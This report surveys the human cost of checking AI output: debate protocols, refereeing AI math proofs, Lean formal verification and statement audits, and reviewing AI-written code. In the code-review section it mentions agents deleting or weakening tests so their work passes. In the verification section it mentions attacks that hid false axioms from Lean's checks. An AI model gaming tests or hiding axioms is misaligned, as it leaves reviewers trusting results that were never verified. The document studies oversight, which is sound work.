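*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human judges the final, smallest claim. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

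An estimator can in principle give each of the 1,024 assertions an equal chance of being the single false one. It can then reject the conclusion without locating the flaw. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it can't find an estimate to correct, so it gains almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win, and that an honest estimator can hold its own on average against a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. The first result requires that the prover can actually answer all the subclaims in its argument. The argument also has to be stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If no subclaim's answer changes with a probability of more than ε, then

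$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some modest number ρ. An argument that isn't stable loses even if it is correct, so the method errs towards rejection. Each claim must also split into only a few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's work contains the factor q·2³ᑫ for q subclaims. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate stability with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a question support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the prover claims that 66 are in favour. If the overall claim is false, at most 49 really are, so at least 17 of the 66 have been misreported. Checking ten of the 66 at random gives a 96% chance of catching at least one. But if the prover claims that only 50 are in favour, a single misreported paper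 could overturn the majority, and a reviewer would have to check 48 of the 50 for the same chance of catching it.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, the opponent can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive in this way. Otherwise, the opponent samples a subclaim and the debate continues there. This makes honesty the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier protocol guaranteed this only on average. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers.

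Ordinary proofs are among the arguments most sensitive to an error in a single step. Suppose one of n necessary steps, chosen at random, is wrong. Each step then has a 1/n chance of being wrong, but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is at least n. These protocols therefore take no less work than checking every step of such a proof. They are better suited to conclusions supported by more evidence than they need, such as those drawn from a large scientific literature.

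An earlier preprint of the prover-estimator paper defined stability using the wrong kind of probability, so the proof of its main theorem failed. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

Both protocols also depend on people judging the final, small claims correctly, but Ought's judges often disagreed about claims of that size. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges with a simpler kind of debate. Across five experiments, 507 participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading AI arguments. With a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

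Debate helped, but random guessing would have scored 50%. The debates were also short, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, and nobody broke a long argument into parts. It is still unknown whether human judges could follow a prover-estimator debate about a long chain.

### Which checks to hand out

A separate reviewer can check a step if the material they receive includes everything that might show the step to be wrong. The other checks need one person who reads the whole argument.

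| Check | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises the step names? | A reviewer with the step and the exact wording of its premises |
| Is the calculation right? | A reviewer with the step, or a program |
| Does a cited theorem apply? | A reviewer with the theorem, the definitions and the current assumptions |
| Do any references run in a circle? | A program, if every step names what it uses |
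| Does the proof answer the question asked? | The whole-argument reader |
| Do terms keep their meaning, and do the cases cover everything? | The whole-argument reader |
| Is contrary or necessary evidence missing? | The whole-argument reader, with the sources |

The person checking a well-organised proof as a whole doesn't have to repeat the step checks, and can read just the problem, the definitions, and each step's premises and conclusion. Assuming this takes a minute per step, it adds less than two hours to the 17 hours of step checks for a 100-step proof. An informal argument takes longer, because the reader also has to know the sources well enough to notice what the argument leaves out, and must be free to object in their own words, not only in quotations.

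This reader should start before the others. If the proof answers the wrong question or skips a case, the reviewers can put off their 17 hours of checking until someone has repaired it.

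## Refereeing research-length proofs, by reading and with a proof checker

First Proof, whose problems were used to test the modular and step-by-step AI verifiers, also has the clearest record of how much work human referees put into research-length AI proofs. For its third batch, in October 2026, mathematicians supplied ten problems that they had solved but not published, each with a human solution of at most 12 pages. Five AI systems had 24 hours to solve them without human help. Thirty expert reviewers then met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them (First Proof, 2026). They scored correctness, exposition and attribution (whether a solution credits earlier work) separately.

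### Thirty referees for two days

The size of the meeting gives a rough upper estimate of the time per solution:

$$\frac{30 \text{ reviewers} \times 2 \text{ days}}{10 \text{ problems} \times 5 \text{ systems}} = 1.2 \text{ reviewer-days per solution}$$

This assumes that every reviewer graded for two full days, that every system answered every problem and that nobody graded outside the meeting. Breaks and general discussion would lower the figure. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems unanswered, and having 45 solutions instead of 50 would raise the figure to 1.3 days. The timetable in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) also allowed grading to continue until 14 October, which could raise it further.

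Each reading of a solution took much less than a day, because several people read each solution. If three reviewers handled each problem, each reviewer read up to five solutions in two days, or about three hours per solution. That is twice as long as Hard2Verify's first readers took, even though these reviewers had to understand each problem only once.

At eight hours a day and the $100 an hour assumed earlier, 1.2 reviewer-days cost $960, so checking ten answers from one system costs about $9,600. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced its ten answers for $36, and seven of them were correct.

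ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines several AI models, cost $1,888 and gave nine correct answers. Including the referees' time, each correct answer costs about $1,280 from ProofCouncil and $1,380 from GPT-6 Astra, although ProofCouncil is about fifty times as expensive before that time is counted. Paying for more computing can therefore make sense if it spares referees some wrong proofs.

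The system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run, and every solution it submitted had major errors. At the average rate, the reviewers spent up to 12 days on these solutions and got no usable proof. First Proof had introduced negative scores for this batch so that a system would score higher by leaving a problem blank, which takes no time to referee, than by answering it wrongly.

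### Correct proofs that took hours to decipher

Some correct solutions in the second batch, in June 2026, were so strange or clunky that mathematicians needed hours to decipher them, Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, said that referees noticed plenty of citations for routine steps and less detail in the most difficult parts. Referees need more detail in the difficult parts, so they have to supply what is missing before they can judge them.

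Other solutions were mathematically correct but followed published work so closely, without citing it, that a journal would have rejected them for plagiarism. A referee can catch this only by knowing the earlier work or searching for it, which takes effort beyond checking the steps.

The graders were paid. Lauren Williams, another organiser, told Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, that grading an AI solution is a "painful, thankless task". Howlett adds that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, but that is calendar time, and a paper probably spends most of it waiting for a reviewer to start.

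Thirty referees also met for two days in June, but they had only four systems to grade, so the same calculation gives 1.5 reviewer-days per solution. The figure fell to 1.2 because the organisers gave the same number of people more to read in the same two days, so the drop doesn't show that refereeing got faster. Over the same four months, the cost of OpenAI's ten answers fell from $117 to $36.

Correctness has improved faster than readability. In the third batch, nine of ProofCouncil's ten solutions were correct, but about a third of the ten received a negative average score for exposition.

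### 722 manuscripts at once

Two days before the October reviewers met, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that reported progress on 372 open problems. At 1.2 reviewer-days each, reading them all would take about 870 reviewer-days, or about four years of work for one person. This estimate is probably far too low, because some of the papers are much longer than anything in First Proof. One paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function is 199 pages long.

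In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the model spent an average of three hours on each result. They very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000. They found that 42% of the results had complete formal proofs. People would have to check the rest by reading.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A referee who checked only the reasoning within either of those two could have approved it.

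When one new proof relies on another, there is more to read. One 62-page manuscript concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release, so anyone verifying it by reading has to check three papers and any other new results they depend on.

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues reported three withdrawals and 14 repairs, and said that repairs are normal in research mathematics. There were still three withdrawals in mid-November. The withdrawals and repairs together make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but this can't serve as an error rate, because it includes only errors that someone found, and few people can have read more than a handful of the papers. None of the three withdrawn papers came with a formal proof.

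### What a proof checker takes over

A formal proof is an argument written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every inference against the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular such language and checker among mathematicians.

A person or an AI writing a Lean proof can use shortcuts, such as a command to work out a routine calculation. Lean expands these into a complete chain of elementary inferences. A small program called the kernel then checks that each inference follows a fixed set of rules. If a shortcut contains a bug and produces a bad inference, the kernel should reject it. A user therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the shortcuts or whoever wrote the proof.

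Formal proofs build on a shared library, Mathlib, so nobody has to prove standard results again. According to Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, written by more than 700 contributors.

The kernel also tracks axioms, which are statements that a proof uses without proving them. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three. Someone has to check the list of axioms for each theorem, because an author can add the desired conclusion as a new axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The list also shows whether a proof relies on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for unfinished steps, which lets a file compile with a gap in it.

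### Writing the formal proof

For decades, people had to write formal proofs by hand, which took far longer than refereeing. The formal version of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal balls, took about 20 work-years. It has around 500,000 lines, so each person wrote about 100 lines per working day.

Part of the difficulty is that formal proofs are longer than ordinary ones. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor, and earlier projects relied on teams of volunteers to fill in the details (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). At one workshop, participants spent five eight-hour days working through the remaining goals for the prime number theorem, a result more than a century old (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026).

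AI has removed most of this labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had produced in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been working on his own formal proof by a more modern route, as he recounts in *FLT* (2026) on his blog, Xena.

Comparing lines per day would exaggerate the gain, because AI systems write much longer proofs than necessary. After the company Math Inc. formalized a result on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, pruning cut the code from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. But human labour has clearly fallen, and not only for famous theorems. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to formalize their own papers.

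### The statement audit

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the claim in the paper. A person has to confirm the match, in a step called the statement audit.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a formal version that looks right at first glance:

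$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as properly formed.

People would discover that slip because they couldn't prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author had also required c to be smaller than a. Then aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ, the theorem would take a line or two to prove, and Lean would rightly certify the proof. Only a reader who compared the formal statement with Fermat's would notice that the proof doesn't establish Fermat's theorem.

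A mathematician who knows Lean can usually make this comparison easily when Mathlib already has the definitions. If it doesn't, they have to read the new definitions too. The table shows how much the amount of reading varies.

| Theorem | Length of the proof | What the auditor has to read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's result on the zeros of the zeta function | 199-page paper | Nine lines, using Mathlib's definition of the function |
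| Classification of finite simple groups | The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | No proof, only a formal statement | Over 10,000 lines |

If auditing each line takes one minute, these audits would take nine minutes, 93 hours and 167 hours. The longest is for the Hodge conjecture, for which the table lists no proof.

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom formalized its proof with AI, and the definitions include 26 exceptional groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because if one of the groups had a faulty definition, the list would probably be incomplete and the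 theorem false. But a proof wouldn't reveal that a statement is too weak.

Buzzard also looked at OpenAI's October release. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, or roughly one in eight, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, so the presence of Lean code wasn't enough to confirm the main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formal proofs were complete.

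### Five experts on Yang–Mills theory

The best-documented audit of a difficult statement concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object, and Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov formed a committee to examine it.

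Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in their second statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, on 3 November, that they were still checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched those standard in physics and mathematics, and that they hoped to finish very soon. They had completed the check by their fourth statement, on 25 November, at most about a month after the announcement. They don't say how many hours they spent, and five senior scientists are unlikely to have worked on it full-time.

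The committee spent almost none of this effort checking the inferences, which it left to the computer. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory, so Douglas and colleagues had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

To notice that a theorem is a bit too weak, a reviewer has to know what physicists require of the theory, and few people do. The committee has since received several other submissions on the subject and says it can't promise to review each one. It had withheld OpenAI's material during the review. After criticism, it released all the remaining material and marked each item as unassessed.

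### Seventeen million lines in a day

When Mathlib already has the right statement, accepting even a huge proof can take very little human time. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function and, through them, the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

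The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's attempts to have Claude write it out for people to read had produced over 250,000 pages, which he didn't release. If each page took an hour, one person would need about 140 years of full-time work to read them.

The Lean community took one day to certify the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through the four checks that Buzzard recommended eight days earlier.

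| Check | Who or what did it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted it for Mathlib | Before the release |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people, who all obtained the same exported proof | 20–21 November |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Community members, with two independent comparison tools | 20–21 November |
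| Is every inference valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers | 20–21 November |

If "dozens" means 50 people who each spent a full working day, checking the Riemann proof took 50 person-days. The true figure may well be lower, because much of the work was waiting for computers. First Proof's reviewers spent up to 60 person-days on about 50 solutions to much smaller problems.

In his announcement, quoted in Quanta Magazine, Alpöge predicts a massive simplification of the argument, probably very soon. A shorter proof would still have to establish the same statement, so the audit would take as long as before. The simplification would mainly help people who want to understand the proof.

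Nobody could have accepted the 17-million-line proof so quickly by reading it. Readers can reject a proof faster than they can accept one, because one error is enough. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

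### Trusting the software

Long proofs still cause practical problems. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in isolation, since an AI-written program could in theory delete his files.

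The kernel can have bugs too. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that Lean accepted several invalid AI-generated proofs in 2026, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, an independently written checker, missed the errors as well. The paper also cites attacks that hid false axioms from the commands people use to list axioms.

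To guard against this, the people who checked the Riemann proof exported it to a plain data file, so that no hidden code could interfere, and ran several checkers written in different programming languages. Two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound.

These safeguards weren't perfect. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), reports that Claude had written con-leche, so Claude helped to produce both the proof and one of its checkers. Huxiu also says that the communities hadn't published the versions and logs of their tools, and that a further kernel run by Andrew Sutherland of MIT was unfinished on 22 November. But a false proof would have had to pass every checker, including those Claude had no part in, and if con-leche's own proof is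 valid, its correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Work on the checkers benefits every later user of Lean, but someone has to audit the statement of each new theorem. As AI systems produce more formal proofs, these audits will therefore probably take up a growing share of the human effort.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have opposed this way of accepting theorems for almost fifty years. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it. They said long mechanical proofs never go through that process because nobody wants to read them.

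Their 2026 paper applies the argument to OpenAI's manuscripts. They write that when proofs take almost no effort to produce and human attention remains limited, a company that releases hundreds of papers at once is asking mathematicians to sort them for free. They also make three objections to formal proof: the formal statement may be wrong, the checker may be wrong, and even a correct proof is of little use if nobody can learn from it.

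The evidence supports DeMillo and Lipton's concern about statements. The Yang–Mills theorem was too weak at first, and dozens of OpenAI's Lean files left out the main result. But they go too far in predicting that formal checking will never give a clean result for truly interesting theorems, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most interesting theorems, passed formal checking.

Their objections to the checkers are only partly right. They include the AI model's reasoning among the things a mathematician has to trust, but the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how the model found it. They are right that a single false theorem in a shared library could let someone prove anything. The Riemann proof limits this danger by depending directly only on Mathlib, and the checkers rechecked the exported proof.

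The objection about usefulness is harder to answer, and many people who accept machine checking agree with much of it. Quanta Magazine expected mathematicians to accept the Riemann proof before anyone fully understood it. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof but said they looked forward to work explaining its ideas. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check available but expects extracting the ideas to take years.

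Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, goes further in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has checked, but calls this an appeal to authority and says he won't know they are true until he has studied them himself. Few mathematicians could meet that standard even for older theorems, since they routinely cite results whose proofs they have never read. Somebody else has usually read those proofs, though, while a proof checked by Lean may have had no human reader.

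*A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the same difficulty for a whole field. If no mathematician has read a proof, it is hard to say in what sense mathematicians as a group know the result. The paper predicts that readable accounts will matter more than verification, because AI agents write much longer proofs than people would and, on their own, rarely find ways to make them readable.

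Hales values mathematics most for its consistency and its reliability as a support for science. A formal proof and a careful audit provide most of what someone with that aim needs. But a number theorist who wants to reuse the methods behind the Riemann proof still has some reading to do, and neither the kernel nor the audit shortens it.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, concludes that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. The Riemann check fits that description, since dozens of people tested the claim and compared results, but they examined the statement and the software instead of the argument.

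*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) gives a more worrying interpretation of the same history. In its account, the 1979 argument mattered less while people had to write every formal proof, because the number of people willing to write them limited how many theorems were certified. AI has removed that limit, but the number of people who can judge what a theorem means hasn't kept up.

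Mathematicians disagree about how to respond. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics protests that mathematicians never asked for the work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large formalization effort but warn that a rushed one would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. For example, hastily written definitions could pile up, leaving later auditors with thousands of lines to read before they can trust a statement.

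DeMillo and Lipton propose that a company with an important result choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone to explain it and answer questions. This would shift some of the effort to the company, which would have to understand the result well enough to defend it. It would also delay correct results. Alpöge admitted that he had released his proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it. He might have struggled to answer questions about it at a meeting, even though the Lean community could certify the theorem in a day.

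## Reviewing AI-written code

Unlike a written proof, a program can be run, and a mistake may show up within seconds as a crash or a wrong number, before anyone has read the code. But running a program shows only what it does with the inputs tried. Tests are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are outcome checks, so they can miss faulty code just as an answer key can miss faulty algebra.

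A coding agent may search files, run commands and try out fixes over hundreds of steps, but the reviewer usually gets a pull request, which is a proposed change to the program shown as lines added and removed. The reviewer normally approves or rejects the change without considering the reasoning that led to it.

### The order of work

Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and an agent changes the shop's program. A reviewer can work in this order:

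1. Read the specification. If the person who instructed the agent wrote "orders over $50", the agent may have correctly built the wrong rule.
2. Check the tests and run them. Tests with orders of $20 and $80 pass whether the code says "more than 50" or "50 or more", so the reviewer adds one for exactly $50. The reviewer also makes sure that the agent hasn't deleted or weakened an existing test.
3. Read the change. The reviewer looks for cases without a test, such as an order in another currency, and for code that colleagues will struggle to maintain.
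4. Check the effects elsewhere. The refund page may use the same rule and start refunding delivery charges that customers never paid. Its code doesn't appear in the pull request, because the agent didn't touch it.

Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, recommends a similar division of labor. Whoever submits a change provides evidence that it works, such as tests and manual checks, so the human reviewer doesn't have to read code that doesn't run and can concentrate on risk, intent and accountability.

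### Passing tests and being accepted

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade solutions to real software issues.

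The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had previously merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of the passing changes were wrong. Those style problems matter less to someone who needs a program once than to people who will modify it for years. The agents also had no chance to respond to feedback, and METR tested models from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

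Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found only one in which the tests had rejected a valid solution.

### What happened to review when output doubled

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers estimate that AI accounts for a 1.5- to 2.1-fold increase.

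Total volume grew 3.1-fold, because more developers were also contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The load per reviewer therefore doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Because the number of pull requests tripled, the number with a written human comment still rose by about two-thirds. The number without any human review rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers with twice the load probably read less closely, although an approval without a comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

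He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. They drew 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The time to merging includes waiting, so the 20% can't be converted into reviewer-hours.

Close review also became slower. Before the increase, 90% of merged pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of when their code was first saved. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes skip close review.

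Few studies have directly timed people reviewing AI-written changes. METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took but doesn't report the results. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), researchers labelled screen recordings to separate the time developers spent reading AI suggestions from the time they spent cleaning up accepted code. The same method would work for timing reviews of finished pull requests.

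In open-source projects, AI-written changes often get no outside review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data had no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. The person who prompted the AI may still have read the code before submitting it, but these records wouldn't show that.

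The gap in human review rates between AI-written and other changes is smaller in AI developers' own open repositories, where *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of change. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review, so the decline there affected all code.

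### Whether reversions measure missed errors

He and colleagues report that at their company, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly while human review decreased. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that it doesn't rule out other problems.

A change is reverted only if someone notices the error, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Even then, the team may write a fix instead. He et al. looked for such fixes. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They were busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repair work. The data didn't show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

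Rapid growth also makes the share of reversions look lower than it is. Suppose teams undo 2% of changes one month after making them, while the number of changes grows by 10% a month. Reversions then make up 1.8% of the current month's changes, which is only slightly too low. But if errors take a year to surface and volume has tripled by then, the share is only about 0.7%.

Even an accurate count wouldn't give the miss rate, which also depends on how many errors reached the reviewers. Reversions may have stayed flat because AI-written code contained fewer serious errors, because the automated reviewers caught them, or because the old human reviews had never caught many.

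Older research gives some reason to expect more bugs when code review is skipped or delayed. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a finding by Bavota and Russo that unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones, as well as a link between longer review queues and defects. Both are correlations from before AI agents wrote much code, and teams may have skipped review mainly when they were already in a hurry. Reversions help detect obvious breakage, but a flat reversion rate is weak evidence that reviewers miss no more problems than before.

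### Coding up 180%, releases up 30%

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all generations of tools combined, commits (saved bundles of code changes) rose by 180% and releases of finished software by 30%. The 30% excludes agents that work on their own, because the researchers had no estimate of those agents' effect on releases.

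| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests opened | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside a developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which AI output is useful only if a person reviews it:

$$\text{usable AI output} = \min(a, \phi h)$$

Here a is the amount of AI output, h is the human effort spent reviewing it, and φ is how much output one unit of effort covers. They then fitted the model to the autocomplete figures. If output at one stage of production grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

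$$(0.75A^{-3} + 0.25)^{-1/3}$$

In the model Demirer and colleagues fitted, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. They call the fit suggestive and don't claim to have identified the real production process.

Their data are consistent with review being the bottleneck but don't show that it is. They assume in their model that review limits output, and their estimates cover lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases, but not hours of review. The human effort in the model also includes design and coordination. For autocomplete, nearly all of the gain had disappeared by the time developers opened a pull request, so colleagues' reviews can't explain the loss. For agents, a large part of the drop comes after that point. Review may well matter there, but so do testing and deciding when to release. A team can also put more changes into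 each release.

He and colleagues observed review directly, and their findings fit poorly with a fixed limit. The company they studied merged about twice as many changes per engineer, while humans reviewed a smaller share of them. A shortage of reviewers can therefore make review shallower without delaying the code.

### Change size and reading speed

The usual advice is to keep changes small and read them slowly. A trade article on CMCrossroads recommends reviewing at most 200 lines at a time, with 400 as the maximum, and reading fewer than 500 lines an hour. The size limit is based on records in which reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes, but those changes may also have had fewer to find, for example if much of the code was repetitive.

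The peer-reviewed evidence on speed supports reviewing code even more slowly. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that reading speed affected the share of defects caught, even after they accounted for the developers' ability. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects. These developers were reviewing their own code, so someone who must first understand an agent's code may need longer.

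The evidence for splitting a code change before review is weaker than the advice to do so suggests. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) gave 28 developers and students about 100 changed lines from a simple arcade game, with three planted defects. Half of them got the code as a single pull request. The others got the same code as two pull requests, one adding a new behaviour for an enemy and the other reorganising existing code.

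| Result | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found (of 42) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Splitting the change reduced false alarms, which was the only statistically significant difference between the groups. It didn't help reviewers find more defects or finish sooner. Both groups read more than 400 lines an hour, and together they missed 56% of the defects.

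A change of 100 lines may be too small for splitting to matter. Di Biase and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in which reviewers did significantly better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones. Experiments with very large changes are hard to run. *First Come First Served* (2022), which tested whether a file's position affects bug finding, notes that a larger change would probably show a stronger effect but might lead more participants to give up.

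Careful reading, at 200 lines an hour, quickly takes more time than a team can spare. The average developer at He and colleagues' company changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. Reading each developer's changes once would take 26 hours a month at the first figure and 63 at the second. Some of those lines are probably routine and need less attention, but reviewers can't cover such an increase just by concentrating harder.

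### Budgeting for a long agent task

Agents increasingly produce changes that would take a person days. Epoch AI, a research institute, had AI models estimate how long an engineer would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex software. On a small but growing share of the days that contributors worked, their output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

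Suppose an agent has to change 2,000 lines to add a feature. It can submit them all at once or as ten pull requests of 200 lines, each of which leaves the program working. The budget below uses Kemerer and Paulk's reading speed. It assumes 15 minutes per pull request for the specification and tests, and 90 minutes at the end to check the finished feature and its effects on the rest of the program.

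| Work | One pull request | Ten pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and tests | 0.25 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Reading 2,000 lines | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Checking the whole | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Total | 11.75 hours | 14 hours |

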